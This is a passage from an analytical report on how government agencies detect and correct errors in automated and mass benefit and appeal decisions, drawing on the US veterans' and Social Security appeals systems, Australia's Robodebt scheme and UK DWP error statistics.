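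The ruling may not settle the matter. Daly cautioned against overstating the significance of this judgment and a companion case, and Amunwa warns against forcing every challenge into one test, since some challenges concern practices rather than documents. Access to justice also has its own line of cases. *Systemic unfairness, access to justice, and futility* describes the relevant risk in those cases as futility, meaning that a rational person with a good claim would be unable to vindicate it. A refusal letter might create that risk if it were so obscure that hardly anyone knew what to contest.

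A claimant would still have to prove the claim. Tomlinson and Sheridan point out in *Judicial Review, Evidence, and Systemic Unfairness in the UK* that a leading 1,098-page textbook on judicial review mentions evidence only in passing. In *Challenges in Reviewing Automated Decision-Making in UK Administrative Justice*, Alshehri (2025) identifies three obstacles to reviewing automated decisions: a lack of transparency, gaps in regulation, and a lack of expertise in the reviewing bodies. Publishing monitoring results would help with transparency.

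Even winning in court may bring little relief. Daly gives the example of the algorithm that Ofqual, England's exam regulator, used to award grades. A student who won could have obtained a declaration that Ofqual had acted unlawfully, but quashing her grade would have left her with none, and a judge would probably not have ordered a university to admit her. Settlements can achieve more. Amunwa mentions a local authority that ended one systemic challenge by agreeing to an independent review of its delays in assessing children's special educational needs, and then adopted a range of the review's recommendations.

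### Reopening the whole affected group

Combining the methods is the most promising answer to the 19,500. Once reviewers trace eight errors in the sample to one misread rule, the agency can search its records for every decision in which the software applied that rule. Suppose there are 30,000 such decisions, including all 8,000 wrong ones. If officials reopened each at £80, the cost of a British reconsideration, and recognised every error, the total would be £2.4 million, or £300 per correction. If they recognised only half the errors, each correction would cost £600. Appeals at £592 each, with half succeeding, cost £1,184 per correction.

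Reopening could take even less work when the decisions came from a fixed rule, because the agency could correct the code and run it again on the stored files. Officials would need to look only at cases that required new facts. If appeals continued for the other 12,000 errors, the agency and the tribunals would together correct about 8,300 of the 20,000, up from 500.

This kind of search works less well when the errors have nothing in common. If the 20 errors in the sample came from 20 different mistakes in people's records, the agency would have nothing to search for. The agency also needs to have kept the data, or staff will have to open files one by one, as they did in New Zealand. The people whose cases it reopens need a letter explaining the new decision and a right to appeal against that decision too, since a second run of the software can also go wrong. Some may have been overpaid,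 so the agency should decide before it starts whether to recover the money.

Marcus and colleagues propose a broader mixture for civil courts, where judges decide cases, not software. They would keep the hearing, but have judges ask unrepresented people the questions a lawyer would have raised, and have court managers look for recurring errors. For example, a judge might ask a tenant who doesn't know what her defence depends on whether she told her landlord about the damp. They find some legal basis in *Turner v. Rogers* (2011), in which the Supreme Court did not require the state to provide a lawyer for a father jailed over unpaid child support, but did require substitute safeguards.

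Evidence from Los Angeles shows the risk of relying on quality checks alone. Staff attorneys there review proposed judgments in certain debt cases that the defendant has not contested. A careful study still found that more than 10% of the judgments had legal defects that should have blocked them or materially reduced the award. Another 30% had faults serious enough to require the creditor to amend or refile. The attorneys reviewed every case rather than a sample, but no debtor was there to dispute the facts.

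### Should institutions replace the official in the loop?

Many laws rely instead on an official who can overrule the software before it does harm. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 such policies and concluded that most of the evidence was against them. People tend to defer to automated advice, and when they depart from it they often make the decision worse. Explaining how the software reached an answer can increase people's trust in it even when it is wrong. In London, police officers judged facial recognition matches to be correct three times as often as they were.

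Green also thinks that the official's presence protects the wrong people, because managers and suppliers can promote a system as better than human judgement and then blame the official for failing to catch a bad decision.

British law gives people rights, in force since 5 February 2026, to contest significant decisions made by software alone. Huq (2026) points out in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* that these rights no longer apply once a person is meaningfully involved, even if AI materially influences the result. If Green is right about how rarely officials catch mistakes, a claimant may lose those rights because an official was involved, yet get very little protection from that official.

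Green proposes institutional oversight instead. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify it in a written report and show by experiment that officials make better decisions with it than without it. Developers would test it first with members of the public and then with the officials. The public or an elected body would have to approve the report, much as the city council in Cambridge, Massachusetts, must approve surveillance technology. After launch, the agency would keep recording when officials overruled the software.

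In the running example, somebody would have to say openly, before any claimant was harmed, whether 20,000 wrong decisions a year was acceptable. That is an advantage over rules that require "appropriate" performance and let the agency define it. But a council can only approve a forecast, and the error rate may change afterwards. Green acknowledges that getting the public to participate properly is an unsolved problem, and a busy council could approve a technical report as uncritically as an official approves a recommendation.

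Green's evidence against human oversight also has exceptions. Child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overruled many of their algorithm's errors. Most of the experiments he cites asked people to judge a prediction, such as whether a defendant would reoffend. A tribunal that hears a claimant explain why her payslips are missing has a different task and better information. Green does criticise the right to ask for human review after a decision, because it puts the burden on the person harmed. Adding other protection is a better response to that problem than taking the right away.

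### What each method can do

| Task | Tribunal appeal | Internal review | Random sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct one person's decision | Yes, if she appeals | Yes, if she asks | Only if reviewers draw her file and the agency reopens it |
| Let her explain her case | Yes, at an oral hearing | Usually only on paper | No |
| Find that the rule is unlawful | Yes | Unlikely | Only if reviewers work from the statute |
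| Estimate the error rate | No | No | Yes |
| Find people wrongly paid | Rarely | Rarely | Yes |
| Check the agency from outside | Yes | No | Only with independent reviewers |

Sampling can safely replace individual review for decisions in the claimant's favour. Daly notes that if software issues only approvals, successful applicants have nothing to take to court, so sampling is the main way to find mistakes. For refusals, a low and independently measured error rate could justify a simpler first review, or a hearing after the decision instead of before it, as in *Mathews*. It could not justify leaving the woman in the 2% with nobody obliged to look at her case.

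## Does reviewing a sample improve later decisions?

The argument for spending money on reviewers instead of hearings depends on the assumption that an agency makes better decisions once it knows where it goes wrong. The best test of that assumption is the random reviews at the US Board of Veterans' Appeals, where judges, not software, made the decisions. Judges also make the disability decisions at the Social Security Administration (SSA), where the results look more encouraging but the evidence is weaker.

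### The experiment at the Board of Veterans' Appeals

The Board set up its quality review programme in 1998. About 90 judges decided some 50,000 cases a year, and a team of full-time attorneys checked a random sample of 5% to 10% of their draft decisions. An attorney who found a legal error wrote the judge a memorandum, so that the judge could correct the draft before the veteran received it. A veteran who was unhappy with the final decision could appeal to the Court of Appeals for Veterans Claims, an independent court that often remands cases (sends them back to the Board).

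Random selection makes this a natural experiment. The reviewed cases should have had the same mix of judges, illnesses and lawyers as the rest, so any later difference between the two groups would be due to the review or to chance. *Quality Review of Mass Adjudication* (Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues, 2019) compared appeals and remands across nearly 600,000 cases decided from 2003 to 2016. It reports no appreciable effect on either outcome and describes its estimates as precise.

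A rough calculation shows how precise the comparison could be. Suppose the attorneys reviewed 30,000 of 600,000 decisions, and veterans appealed 8% of all decisions, about the share the Board reported in 2023. The margin of error on the difference in appeal rates between reviewed and unreviewed decisions would be about 0.3 percentage points. If review had cut the appeal rate from 8% to 7.5%, the comparison should have detected it.

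A drop in remands would be harder to detect. If three quarters of appeals end in a remand, 6% of all decisions come back. Suppose the attorneys faulted 7% of drafts and the judges fixed every one, so that none came back. If those drafts would otherwise have come back no more often than the rest, the remand rate would have fallen only from 6% to about 5.6%, just enough to detect. If the judges had fixed half, the improvement could easily have gone unnoticed. Faulted drafts were probably more likely than others to come back, which would make a real improvement easier to detect. The result is therefore strong evidence that this programme achieved very little, but weaker evidence about what a stricter one could achieve, because these attorneys faulted so few drafts.

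The comparison also provides little evidence about whether judges learned from the memoranda. A judge who did would have applied the lesson to every later case, so decisions in reviewed and unreviewed cases would have improved together. But judges had few memoranda to learn from. Each decided about 555 cases a year, and a 5% sample would have included about 28 of them. With errors in 5% to 9% of drafts, a judge would have received one to three memoranda a year.

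### What the accuracy rate measured

For over a decade the Board told Congress and the public that 91% to 95% of its decisions were accurate. But when the attorneys found no error in a decision and the veteran appealed, the court sent it back nearly three quarters of the time, according to *New research finds flaws in veterans' claims system*, a summary by the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, where Ho is a senior fellow.

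Appealed decisions are not a random selection, so the fact that the court sent back three quarters of them does not mean that three quarters of all approved decisions were wrong. Of 1,000 decisions with a reported accuracy of 94%, the attorneys would have passed 940. If veterans appealed 8% of those, about 75 would have reached the court, and the court would have sent back 56. Counting all 56 as errors would lower the accuracy rate to about 88%. The true rate could be lower still, since nobody outside the Board examined the other 865.

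Ho and David Marcus give a better comparison in a SIEPR opinion article, *When the VA misrepresents performance, veterans suffer*. They report that the attorneys found defective reasoning one sixth as often as the court did in the same decisions. Because the decisions were the same, selection can't explain the gap.

David Ames, who had run the quality review office, and his colleagues think the programme was ineffective "likely by design". Each error the office's attorneys caught could help a veteran, but it also lowered the accuracy rate that the Board presented to Congress. A lenient standard kept the rate high, and internal records led the researchers to conclude that the Board used the programme to mollify its overseers. Ames said the attorneys were producing "an essentially arbitrary number that glossed over quality problems".

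Ames knew the programme from the inside, but he had also designed a pilot for a different kind of review, so he was not a neutral observer. Other evidence supports his account. In 2010 the department's own general counsel questioned the accuracy rates because the court was sending back so many cases. In 2018 the Board raised its output by 62%, from 52,661 decisions to 85,288, and reported an accuracy rate of 94%. A judge had to decide 25 to 30 cases a week, each typically with thousands of pages of exhibits. One said, "I could have integrity here or I could stay employed." Quality may have held up, but a rate that barely changes when judges have much less time for each case may not measure quality well.

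The Board instead blames the court's side of the process. In comments printed with a GAO director's testimony to Congress (Curda 2023, *VA Disability Benefits*), it pointed out that most remands come from an agreement between the veteran's lawyer and the department's lawyers, without a ruling by a judge. It considers many of these agreements subjective. About three quarters of the recorded reasons for remand are inadequate explanations by the Board, and no statute defines an adequate one. The law can also change after the Board decides. The court reverses only one or two dozen of the 7,000 to 9,000 cases that reach it each year.

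These are fair objections to treating every remand as a wrong decision. But the small number of reversals is not strong evidence that the decisions were right, because the court can reverse a finding only if it is clearly erroneous. Court officials also told GAO that an agreed remand generally involves an acknowledged mistake or a need for more information. Nor do the objections explain why reviewed decisions fared no better than unreviewed ones, since both groups faced the same court, lawyers and changes in the law. Still, if remands depend largely on whether a good lawyer can find a gap in the explanation, fixing clear legal errors might help some veterans without changing the remand rate much.

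### What auditors found in 2023, and what the Board did next

GAO examined the programme again after the academic study, and Curda reported the results to Congress in November 2023. The attorneys were still looking only for errors that the Board called "undebatable". A majority of the team and its chief had to agree that a problem met this definition before the attorneys could send the judge any feedback. The judge could then ignore the feedback, and the Board did not track whether judges made the corrections.

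The sampling was reasonably good. In fiscal 2022 the attorneys reviewed 1,779 randomly chosen drafts from the newer of the Board's two appeal systems and found errors in 144, or 8.1%. GAO estimated from this sample that between 1,620 and 2,220 of the system's 23,529 decisions that year might have contained an error before any corrections. But a single official calculated the accuracy rate, and nobody checked the work. The Board had also lost the original error data for two of the four years GAO examined.

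The Board knew which errors were common but had not studied their causes. From 2020 to 2022 the most common error, at 31% of all errors, was sending cases back to the department for unnecessary work. Officials suspected that judges were applying the rules of the older appeal system to the newer one because they wanted to help the veteran, but had not confirmed this. Errors about which issues the Board had power to decide fell from about 20% of the total to 4% in 2022, and officials could not say why. If a training course caused the drop, the Board had missed a chance to learn what worked.

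Most of the judges and staff attorneys in GAO's discussion groups found the memoranda, monthly error digests and training generally helpful. Some preferred an unofficial blog that colleagues had started about recent court decisions, because it was quicker and more detailed. The groups were small, so these opinions may not be typical.

GAO's web page for *VA Disability Benefits* (2023) tracks the report's four recommendations, two of which GAO had closed by July 2025. In December 2024 the Board had adopted written procedures for calculating the rate, which it renamed the "quality assurance rate", and for storing the data. The Board now asks judges to reply to each error memorandum within ten days, saying whether the correction will be made. It uses the replies to calculate a compliance rate, which officials describe as high. This is an improvement, but the rate is based on what judges say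 they have done or will do. To know whether the veteran received a corrected decision, someone would have to compare the final version with the memorandum.

The recommendation to investigate root causes was still open in March 2025. The Board had hired a consultant to write a plan and evaluate possible remedies. Judges were receiving monthly reports on any of their decisions that the court had sent back, and officials said that such cases now returned automatically to the judge who had signed the decision. GAO was waiting for evidence of this. The Board rejected the fourth recommendation, to study how consistently its judges decide, because it feared the study would threaten their independence. GAO replied that it wanted only to find out whether some judges had misunderstood the law, not to force them to agree.

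### Social Security's coded errors

SSA's appeals office started from a similar position. *A Government Success Story* (Ray and Lubbers, 2015) describes earlier reviews of small random samples that produced reports but did little to change decisions. The usual reasons for returning cases stayed much the same from year to year. The account needs some caution because it relies on the personal observations of Gerald Ray, an appeals judge who saw those reviews and then helped build their replacement.

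Claimants who lose before one of SSA's roughly 1,500 hearing judges can ask the Appeals Council to review the decision. The Council's staff used to write up each case in their own words. They knew from experience which mistakes were common but could not count them, so they had trouble persuading anyone to change a policy or a training course.

In 2008 the Council began recording its reviews as structured data. Its members had mapped SSA's policies into a decision tree with about 2,000 possible outcomes. A reviewer follows the relevant branches and answers questions from a bank of more than 500. For example, if a judge found that a claimant could still do some kind of work but skipped a question that policy required first, the reviewer records that omission under a standard heading. By 2012 the Council was tracking 170 types of error.

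The office used the coded reasons to draw heat maps, grids in which darker colours mark more frequent errors. If one judge often made a mistake that colleagues rarely made, that judge probably needed training, but if nearly everyone made it, the policy was probably unclear. Glaze, Ho and colleagues (2022) report in *Artificial Intelligence for Adjudication* that the office made hundreds of changes to its procedural manual, and that nearly all the errors were inadvertent and usually came from shortcuts judges had developed to save time.

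SSA also gave judges an online tool, "How MI Doing?", that shows them which of their decisions were sent back and why, and links to training on each mistake. A judge who never misapplies the rule on past work, for example, does not have to take training on it.

Much of this individual feedback must have come from appeals rather than random samples. In fiscal 2013 the Council settled 176,251 requests for review. It returned about 17% of all the cases it disposed of, and at that rate about 30,000 of those requests would have been returned, or 20 per judge. Its random sample of decisions that nobody had appealed contained 6,167 cases that year, about four per judge, and most had no error. The sample was large enough to measure quality by region, which was its purpose, but too small to measure it for each judge.

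Up to 2015, the random sample consisted mainly of awards, although the office hoped to add refusals. A judge's wrongful refusal therefore contributed to the feedback mainly if the claimant appealed.

### Did Social Security's decisions improve?

Ray and Lubbers present figures for 2010 to 2014, the first years of the expanded system. The last row of the table below combines the two rows above it.

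| | 2010 | 2013 | 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Council decisions that returned a case to a judge | 21.8% | 17.1% | 14.3% |
| Appealable Council decisions that claimants took to court | 16.2% | 13.7% | 14.0% |
| Court remands as a share of new court cases | 49.5% | 37.2% | 47.4% |
| Court remands per 100 appealable Council decisions | 8.0 | 5.1 | 6.7 |

The first row shows a large fall, about a third in four years. But the Council decides which cases to return, and its workload per employee rose from about 100 requests in 2011 to 146 in 2013. Returns could have fallen because the hearing judges made better decisions or because reviewers had less time to find faults.

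Courts provide a more independent check, and their remand figures show less improvement. Remands per 100 appealable decisions fell by more than a third by 2013, then rose in 2014, reversing more than half of that fall. Remands often concern cases filed in earlier years, so the ratio can jump when the number of new cases changes. Even so, the 2014 figure was about the same as in 2011. Ray and Lubbers write that court remands had declined, which was true over the whole period but plays down the rebound in their table.

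In a report on judges who decided unusually many cases and granted unusually many of them, SSA's Inspector General wrote that the share of examined decisions with quality problems fell from 66% in 2010 to 28% in 2013. Besides giving these judges feedback, SSA was monitoring them more closely and limiting their caseloads. Any of these measures could have contributed to the drop, and extreme results often become less extreme without intervention. There was no comparison group of similar judges who didn't get feedback, so nobody can tell how much of the drop was due to the feedback.

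### Software that checks the draft

The coded data later helped SSA build Insight, its software for checking draft decisions. The program extracts the judge's findings, combines them with the agency's records, and looks for possible errors using fixed rules and machine learning. For instance, if a decision cites a rule for older claimants, Insight can check the rule against the claimant's date of birth. It does not decide any part of the claim or propose a remedy, and staff must check whether each warning is right.

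Insight could extend checking from a sample to nearly every draft, as The Regulatory Review notes, while errors are still easy to correct. Appeals staff began testing it in January 2017, and SSA had given it to all hearing-office decision writers by September 2018.

*The Social Security Administration's Use of Insight Software to Identify Potential Anomalies* (SSA Office of the Inspector General, 2019) gives the most detailed results. This audit report describes an internal study of about 50,000 cases at the appeals office, where analysts could choose whether to use Insight. Senior staff returned 12.6% of the cases that analysts had prepared with Insight, compared with 21.5% of those prepared without it. Analysts who used the software recorded 0.9 errors per case, compared with 0.7 without it, and finished 4.7 days sooner.

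A gap of nine percentage points across so many cases is too large to be due to chance, but it might reflect differences in who used the software. Conscientious analysts may have been keener to try a new checking tool, and their work might have been returned less often even without it. Insight also did not handle dismissals or partly favourable decisions. If the study counted those as cases without Insight, the two groups contained different kinds of work. The results are promising, but they probably overstate the software's effect.

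These figures also measure how well analysts reviewed decisions that judges had already issued. Finding 0.9 errors instead of 0.7 means that the analysts noticed more errors, but it doesn't show whether the judges made fewer. To learn whether Insight improved the original decisions, SSA needed to compare hearing offices that had it with offices that did not. The staged launch was a good opportunity to do this, because five sites started a year before the rest. But SSA tracked only how often writers used the tool and which warnings it gave, and did not measure whether fewer of their cases were remanded. In 2017 SSA expected Insight to reduce remands, but by February 2019 it was telling the auditors that using the software did not guarantee fewer remands.

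Of the 274 users who answered the auditors' survey, about 74% found the warnings useful and 80% thought they were accurate. When SSA tested two of the warnings, they were correct more than 86% of the time. But SSA's policy office, which is responsible for keeping disability policy consistent, had not reviewed the warnings. A warning that misstated a policy could mislead writers across the country in the same way.

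SSA at first made Insight compulsory for writers only on fully favourable decisions, though it planned to include refusals later. The compulsory checks therefore protected the agency against wrongful awards before they protected claimants against wrongful refusals. Glaze and colleagues, who include the software's creator, acknowledged in 2022 that formal evaluations of its effect on accuracy and remands were still limited.

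### From an error to a changed decision

| Step | Veterans board | Social Security appeals office |
|---|---|---|
| Choose cases | Random drafts | Appeals, a random sample and reviews of suspected problems |
| Define an error | A mistake that the reviewers consider undebatable | A departure from the steps that policy requires |
| Record it | Memorandum and broad categories; two years of data lost | Standard codes for about 170 types |
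| Look for the cause | No systematic analysis by 2023 | Compares judges, offices and policies |
| Tell the judge | One to three memoranda a year, plus general digests | The judge's own returned cases, with training on each error |
| Correct the case | The judge chooses; no tracking until December 2024 | The Council can change or return it within a time limit |
| Prevent the next error | Training, with unknown results | Training, clearer policies and automatic checks on drafts |
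| Evidence of an effect | Random selection; no appreciable effect | Before-and-after figures and voluntary users; some improvement, cause uncertain |

The two programmes differed first in how they defined an error. A reviewer who ignores anything debatable will miss many of the weak explanations that lead courts to return cases. SSA's reviewers had a long list of required steps to check, which made missing steps easier to see and count. They could also tell a judge what to do differently next time, whereas the Board's judges would have learned from a falling accuracy rate only that something was wrong.

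However, SSA did not correct everything it found. Its system was designed more to help later claimants than those whose cases it reviewed. It usually reviewed a particular judge's work or a suspected problem after the deadline for changing the decisions had passed. It used the results for training and generally left the decisions alone, even those that broke policy.

At the Board, random selection did not remove the incentive to prefer lenient reviewers, and it would not remove that incentive at an agency that checks its own software.

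Other features of the two cases are specific to judges. A judge can disagree with a memorandum, forget a training course or invoke judicial independence, and persuading one judge does not persuade the other 89. When fixed rules are written in code, one correction is enough, but the finding has to reach someone with the authority to alter the program, because a memorandum to the official who signed the letter would change nothing.

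## Why do known errors persist in later decisions?

Lawyers questioned the method behind Australia's Robodebt scheme before it began. From 2015, the Department of Human Services used software to find welfare recipients who seemed to have under-reported their earnings, and demanded repayment. Tribunals ruled against the method about 210 times, but the department kept using it until late 2019. By then it had raised 794,000 debts without legal basis against 526,000 people, according to the law professor Terry Carney (2026) in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*.

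### How averaging produced a debt

Australian benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight. The tax office recorded only what an employer had paid over a year or another period of employment. Robodebt's software divided this total evenly among the fortnights and compared the average with the earnings the person had reported. If the average was higher, the department asked the person for an explanation. If the person did not reply or could not prove the reported figure, the software recalculated the benefit as though the person had earned the average each fortnight.

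Suppose a casual worker earns $26,000 in a year by working for 13 fortnights at $2,000 each, and has no work in the other 13. Under simplified benefit rules, she can get $500 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar she earns above $100. She claims only while she is out of work, truthfully reports no earnings, and receives the correct amount, 13 × $500 = $6,500.

If her employer's records give the whole year as her period of employment, the software puts her income at $26,000 / 26 = $1,000 a fortnight. Her benefit on that income would be

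$500 − 0.5 × ($1,000 − $100) = $50

The software therefore calculates an overpayment of $450 in each of the 13 fortnights, or $5,850 in total. The department could also add a 10% penalty, which it called a recovery fee, bringing the total to $6,435. She would have to repay almost everything she had received, although she owed nothing.

The calculation would have been right for somebody who earned $1,000 every fortnight, but many people on benefits have irregular work. The social policy scholar Peter Whiteford pointed out on the website Austaxpolicy that governments had amended social security law more than 20 times since 1980 to encourage claimants to take part-time and casual jobs. The scheme was most likely to be wrong about claimants who took these jobs.

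Officials had used averaging before Robodebt, but only in limited circumstances, and often after the claimant had agreed that the average was accurate. They had also contacted employers themselves, whereas under Robodebt the claimant had to find the evidence, sometimes for earnings from five years earlier. The software could raise 20,000 debts a week, as many as officials had previously raised in a year.

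### The warnings

In 2014 the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare law and policy, obtained legal advice that averaging might not be consistent with the legislation. The Department of Human Services still developed the scheme. In March 2015 the proposal went to the cabinet's expenditure committee as one of 51 from the same portfolio, and it did not mention averaging or the legal problem. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), ministers on the committee worked mainly from summaries, with "usually scant regard to the attachments". The report also found that one senior Human Services official had deliberately misled Social Services by telling its staff that the scheme would not involve averaging.

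The department's pilot also implied that, at full scale, 60% of the planned interventions would lead to debts that were probably inaccurate because they were based on averaging. This finding comes from *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*, a selection from the official inquiry's report by the advocacy group Self Employed Australia. With 866,857 interventions planned, the department could expect about 520,000 such debts. It had this warning early enough to act, but senior staff measured success by the number of reviews completed and the money saved.

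After public criticism, the Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated the scheme in early 2017. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that a second senior official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman's office during that investigation. In April the Ombudsman reported that the scheme was operating consistently with the law, and the department restarted it after having paused it in January. In 2018 the department's secretary raised concerns with its chief lawyer about the scheme's legality.

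Meanwhile, claimants were winning at the Administrative Appeals Tribunal. Its first tier heard welfare cases in private and did not publish its reasons. An appeal by the government would have led to a public hearing and a public ruling at the second tier, but the government did not appeal any of the roughly 210 decisions against the method. Carney and the official inquiry both concluded that this was deliberate, because a public ruling would have been hard to limit to one person's debt. The Canberra Times quotes the inquiry's finding that the department "felt free to reject the reasoning in those decisions". The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023) reports that the official who ran the department's internal reviews admitted she had never read a 2017 ruling that the debts were legally unenforceable.

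Only about one debt in 2,000, or some 400 in all, reached the tribunal. The tribunal ruled against the method in roughly half of those cases, or about one in 3,800 of all debts. Claimants first had to go through two stages of internal review, and the department often delayed the formal decision they needed before they could appeal. Nobody knows how many gave up before reaching the tribunal.

The scheme ended after the government's most senior legal adviser, the Solicitor-General, advised in September 2019 that parts of it did not comply with the law. In November, the Federal Court declared that a debt calculated by averaging was unlawful. The court's order was public, and the government could not treat the case as a private dispute with one claimant.

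### What the royal commission found, and what has changed

In July 2023, a royal commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, found that the scheme was unlawful, often inaccurate and cruel, and that officials had dishonestly concealed its lack of legal foundation. The government repaid $746 million to about 381,000 people. Carney puts the total cost of repayments, cancelled debts and compensation at $2.4 billion after a further settlement in 2025.

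Some attribute the failure at least partly to incompetence or ignorance rather than dishonesty. Justice Murphy, who approved the first settlement of the claimants' class action in 2021, thought that ministers and senior officials should have known averaging was unreliable, but saw little evidence that they knew it was unlawful. He wrote that a "stuff-up" is usually a better explanation than a conspiracy. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found corrupt conduct by two officials and cleared the four other people it investigated. It also blamed the compliance branch's "profound ignorance" of social security law.

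Ignorance and concealment need different remedies. Showing the 210 rulings to the right people might have changed the department's course if they had not known about them, but if officials were hiding the problem, someone outside the department needed to publish the rulings. Robodebt involved both ignorance and concealment, so better internal reporting would probably not have been enough.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme's *Report* (2023) lists 56 numbered recommendations, all of which the Australian Government accepted, at least in principle. The government rejected an additional recommendation to end the automatic exemption of cabinet documents from freedom of information requests. By February 2026, it had carried out the recommendations on legal advice in budget proposals and on cooperation with the Ombudsman. A new tribunal with wider powers replaced the old one in October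 2024.

Progress on automation itself has been slower. The commission suggested a common legal framework for automated government services and a body to monitor and audit them. In July 2026 the government promised to develop a framework, but Carney found little sign of how anyone would enforce it. A change to privacy law that takes effect on 10 December 2026 may require agencies to disclose that they use automated systems, but not how those systems work.

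### Thirty-eight years of qualified accounts

Errors can also persist when a department publishes them every year. In Britain, DWP draws samples of benefit payments and estimates how much of its spending is wrong. Its figures cover decisions of every kind, whether officials or software made them, so they do not measure the accuracy of automated decisions. The National Audit Office's *Report on Accounts* (2026) gives these estimates for 2025-26, when DWP spent £311.2 billion on benefits and pensions:

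| DWP's category | Amount | Cause, as DWP classifies it |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud | £6.8 billion overpaid | Claimant, with suspected intent |
| Claimant error | £2.0 billion overpaid | Claimant, without intent |
| Official error | £1.1 billion overpaid | DWP, a local authority or the tax authority |
| Official error | £1.2 billion underpaid | DWP, a local authority or the tax authority |
| Unfulfilled eligibility | £3.7 billion unpaid | Claimant who did not report something that would raise the benefit |

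Overpayments through official error have stayed at 0.3% to 0.4% of spending since 2019-20, and underpayments at 0.4% to 0.5%. The accounts have carried a qualified audit opinion for 38 years running, because fraud and error in benefits other than the State Pension were too high for the auditor to confirm that the money had gone where Parliament intended.

A steady rate does not prove that officials are repeating the same mistakes, since DWP could have fixed old ones while new ones appeared. DWP has not published enough to show which happened. In February 2026 the Public Accounts Committee asked DWP to explain how it would address the root causes of official error. DWP's next annual report described work on overpayments in general, and in July the National Audit Office repeated that DWP should consider the causes of official error specifically.

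Since 2018-19, the auditor has also disputed who is to blame for some of the errors. When claimants fail to declare income from another benefit, DWP sometimes records the overpayment as claimant error, even though its own records show that it pays them that benefit. In 2025-26 DWP overpaid an estimated £62 million by failing to take other benefits into account, and reclassifying all of it would increase overpayments through official error by only about 6%. But the classification affects the remedy, because DWP might respond to claimant error by sending more reminders, when fixing its own error requires connecting two of its databases.

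The auditor may now raise the threshold for qualifying the accounts, which has been 1% of spending. He thinks DWP could not get below 1% without redesigning benefits or paying for much more intensive checks. A good argument for the change is that a warning repeated every year gives little information about whether a department is improving. In 2025-26 Universal Credit's overpayment rate fell to its lowest since the full rollout, and the auditor still qualified his opinion. But with a higher threshold, DWP could one day get a clean opinion while making as many mistakes as before.

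### A rate without a cause

Known errors persist partly because an overall rate gives managers little to work on. Universal Credit's overpayment rate fell from 9.7% to 8.5% in 2025-26, but the rate for all benefits fell by only 0.1 percentage points. Universal Credit still has one of the highest rates, and it had grown from 22.3% of spending to 25.7%. Multiplying its share of spending by its overpayment rate gives about 2.2% in both years, so its growth cancelled out the improvement. Someone looking only at the rate for all benefits would have missed the improvement in Universal Credit.

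Error figures are more useful when they show what caused the errors. Overpayments of Personal Independence Payment, a disability benefit, rose from 1.3% to 2.3% of spending, mainly because more claimants had not reported that their condition had improved or their needs had fallen. The Department for Work and Pensions can respond by changing its letters or the timing of its reviews. The category "official error" is harder to act on because it combines delays, mistaken assessments and other failures at three kinds of public body.

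The best-documented remedy comes from the US Social Security appeals office, which classified errors in detail and used the results to guide changes to its manuals and training. The effect on later decisions is uncertain.

### Rulings that never reach the programmers

A tribunal sends its decision to the claimant and to the department's legal or appeals staff, who can carry it out by changing only that claimant's record. The team responsible for the code may never hear of the ruling unless somebody recognises that it affects a general rule. Carney writes that Australian departments commonly dismissed tribunal decisions as inconsistent or as relevant only to their own facts. He also cites the legal scholar Gráinne McKeever's view that British arrangements for using tribunal decisions to correct systemic errors are "virtually non-existent".

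Australia has tried to fix this through its new Administrative Review Tribunal. The tribunal's president must notify ministers, agencies and a separate Administrative Review Council of systemic problems in the tribunal's cases. An agency that receives such a referral has three months to report what it has done.

The first referral, in December 2024, concerned how benefit officials handled earnings from a pay period that overlapped two benefit fortnights. Services Australia, the successor to the Department of Human Services, had applied the law wrongly, causing at least 100,000 overpayments and underpayments. The tribunal identified the problem quickly, and the government had already suspended recovery of the affected debts. This was a better start than the old tribunal made with Robodebt, but the referral did not force the government to correct anything. The council decided in March 2025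 not to hold an inquiry.

The system also relies on affected cases reaching the tribunal. It did not detect another fault, in which software was unlawfully cancelling unemployment payments. If only one wrong decision in 2,000 reaches a judge, an error affecting 1,000 people has roughly a 40% chance of coming before a judge even once.

### Responsibility split between bodies

In Robodebt, the Department of Social Services was responsible for the law, the Department of Human Services ran the software, and the tax office supplied the data. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, an official at Social Services accepted an assurance that Human Services would not use averaging, and failed to check. The tax office told the royal commission that it had taken no specific steps to make sure that every use of its data was lawful under social security law.

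In Britain, Universal Credit depends on earnings figures that employers report to the tax authority. If a figure is wrong, benefit staff may have to rely on the employer or the tax authority to correct it, and the claimant may not know whom to ask.

The royal commission recommended that the two Australian departments revise their working agreement to require them to consult each other and disclose legal advice wherever their work overlapped. By February 2026 the government had carried out most of the group of recommendations that included this one, but it is too early to judge the result. In 2025 the Ombudsman criticised poor coordination over the unlawful cancellations, this time involving the employment department, though much of that failure began before the reforms. The political scientist Jacob Priergaard, whose work Carney draws on, doubts that such measures will be enough, because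 one department still sets policy and another delivers it.

### Contracts with outside firms

An agency may also have contracts that depend on a faulty system. Australia uses a statistical tool, the Job Seeker Classification Instrument, to decide how much help an unemployed person gets from private employment services. For years the tool also determined how much the government paid the firm helping that person. According to a chapter in *Automated States* (Bednarz and Zalnieriute, 2023), the payments rewarded firms for concentrating on people who needed little help to find work and neglecting those with complex problems. A wrong score could affect both the help a jobseeker received and the firm's income.

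The government's remedy was a new payment system that separated a firm's fee from the level of service. This gave firms more flexibility, but the government kept the scoring tool. According to the same chapter, the employment system and the tool changed little for nearly two decades after critics first raised the risks. The chapter cites an explanation that attributes this to habit and low cost. In May 2026 the government announced that it would replace the tool.

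These were contracts for job services, and there is less evidence about contracts for software. Carney, citing a 2022 tribunal case in New South Wales, argues that existing accountability rules do not cover algorithms owned by private companies. A reviewer who finds a pattern of errors in such a system may be unable to trace the cause. Carney proposes requiring agencies to negotiate full access to the code or replace the system, even if building their own costs more, but an agency midway through a long contract would be in a weak position to negotiate.

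### Rules that only parliament can change

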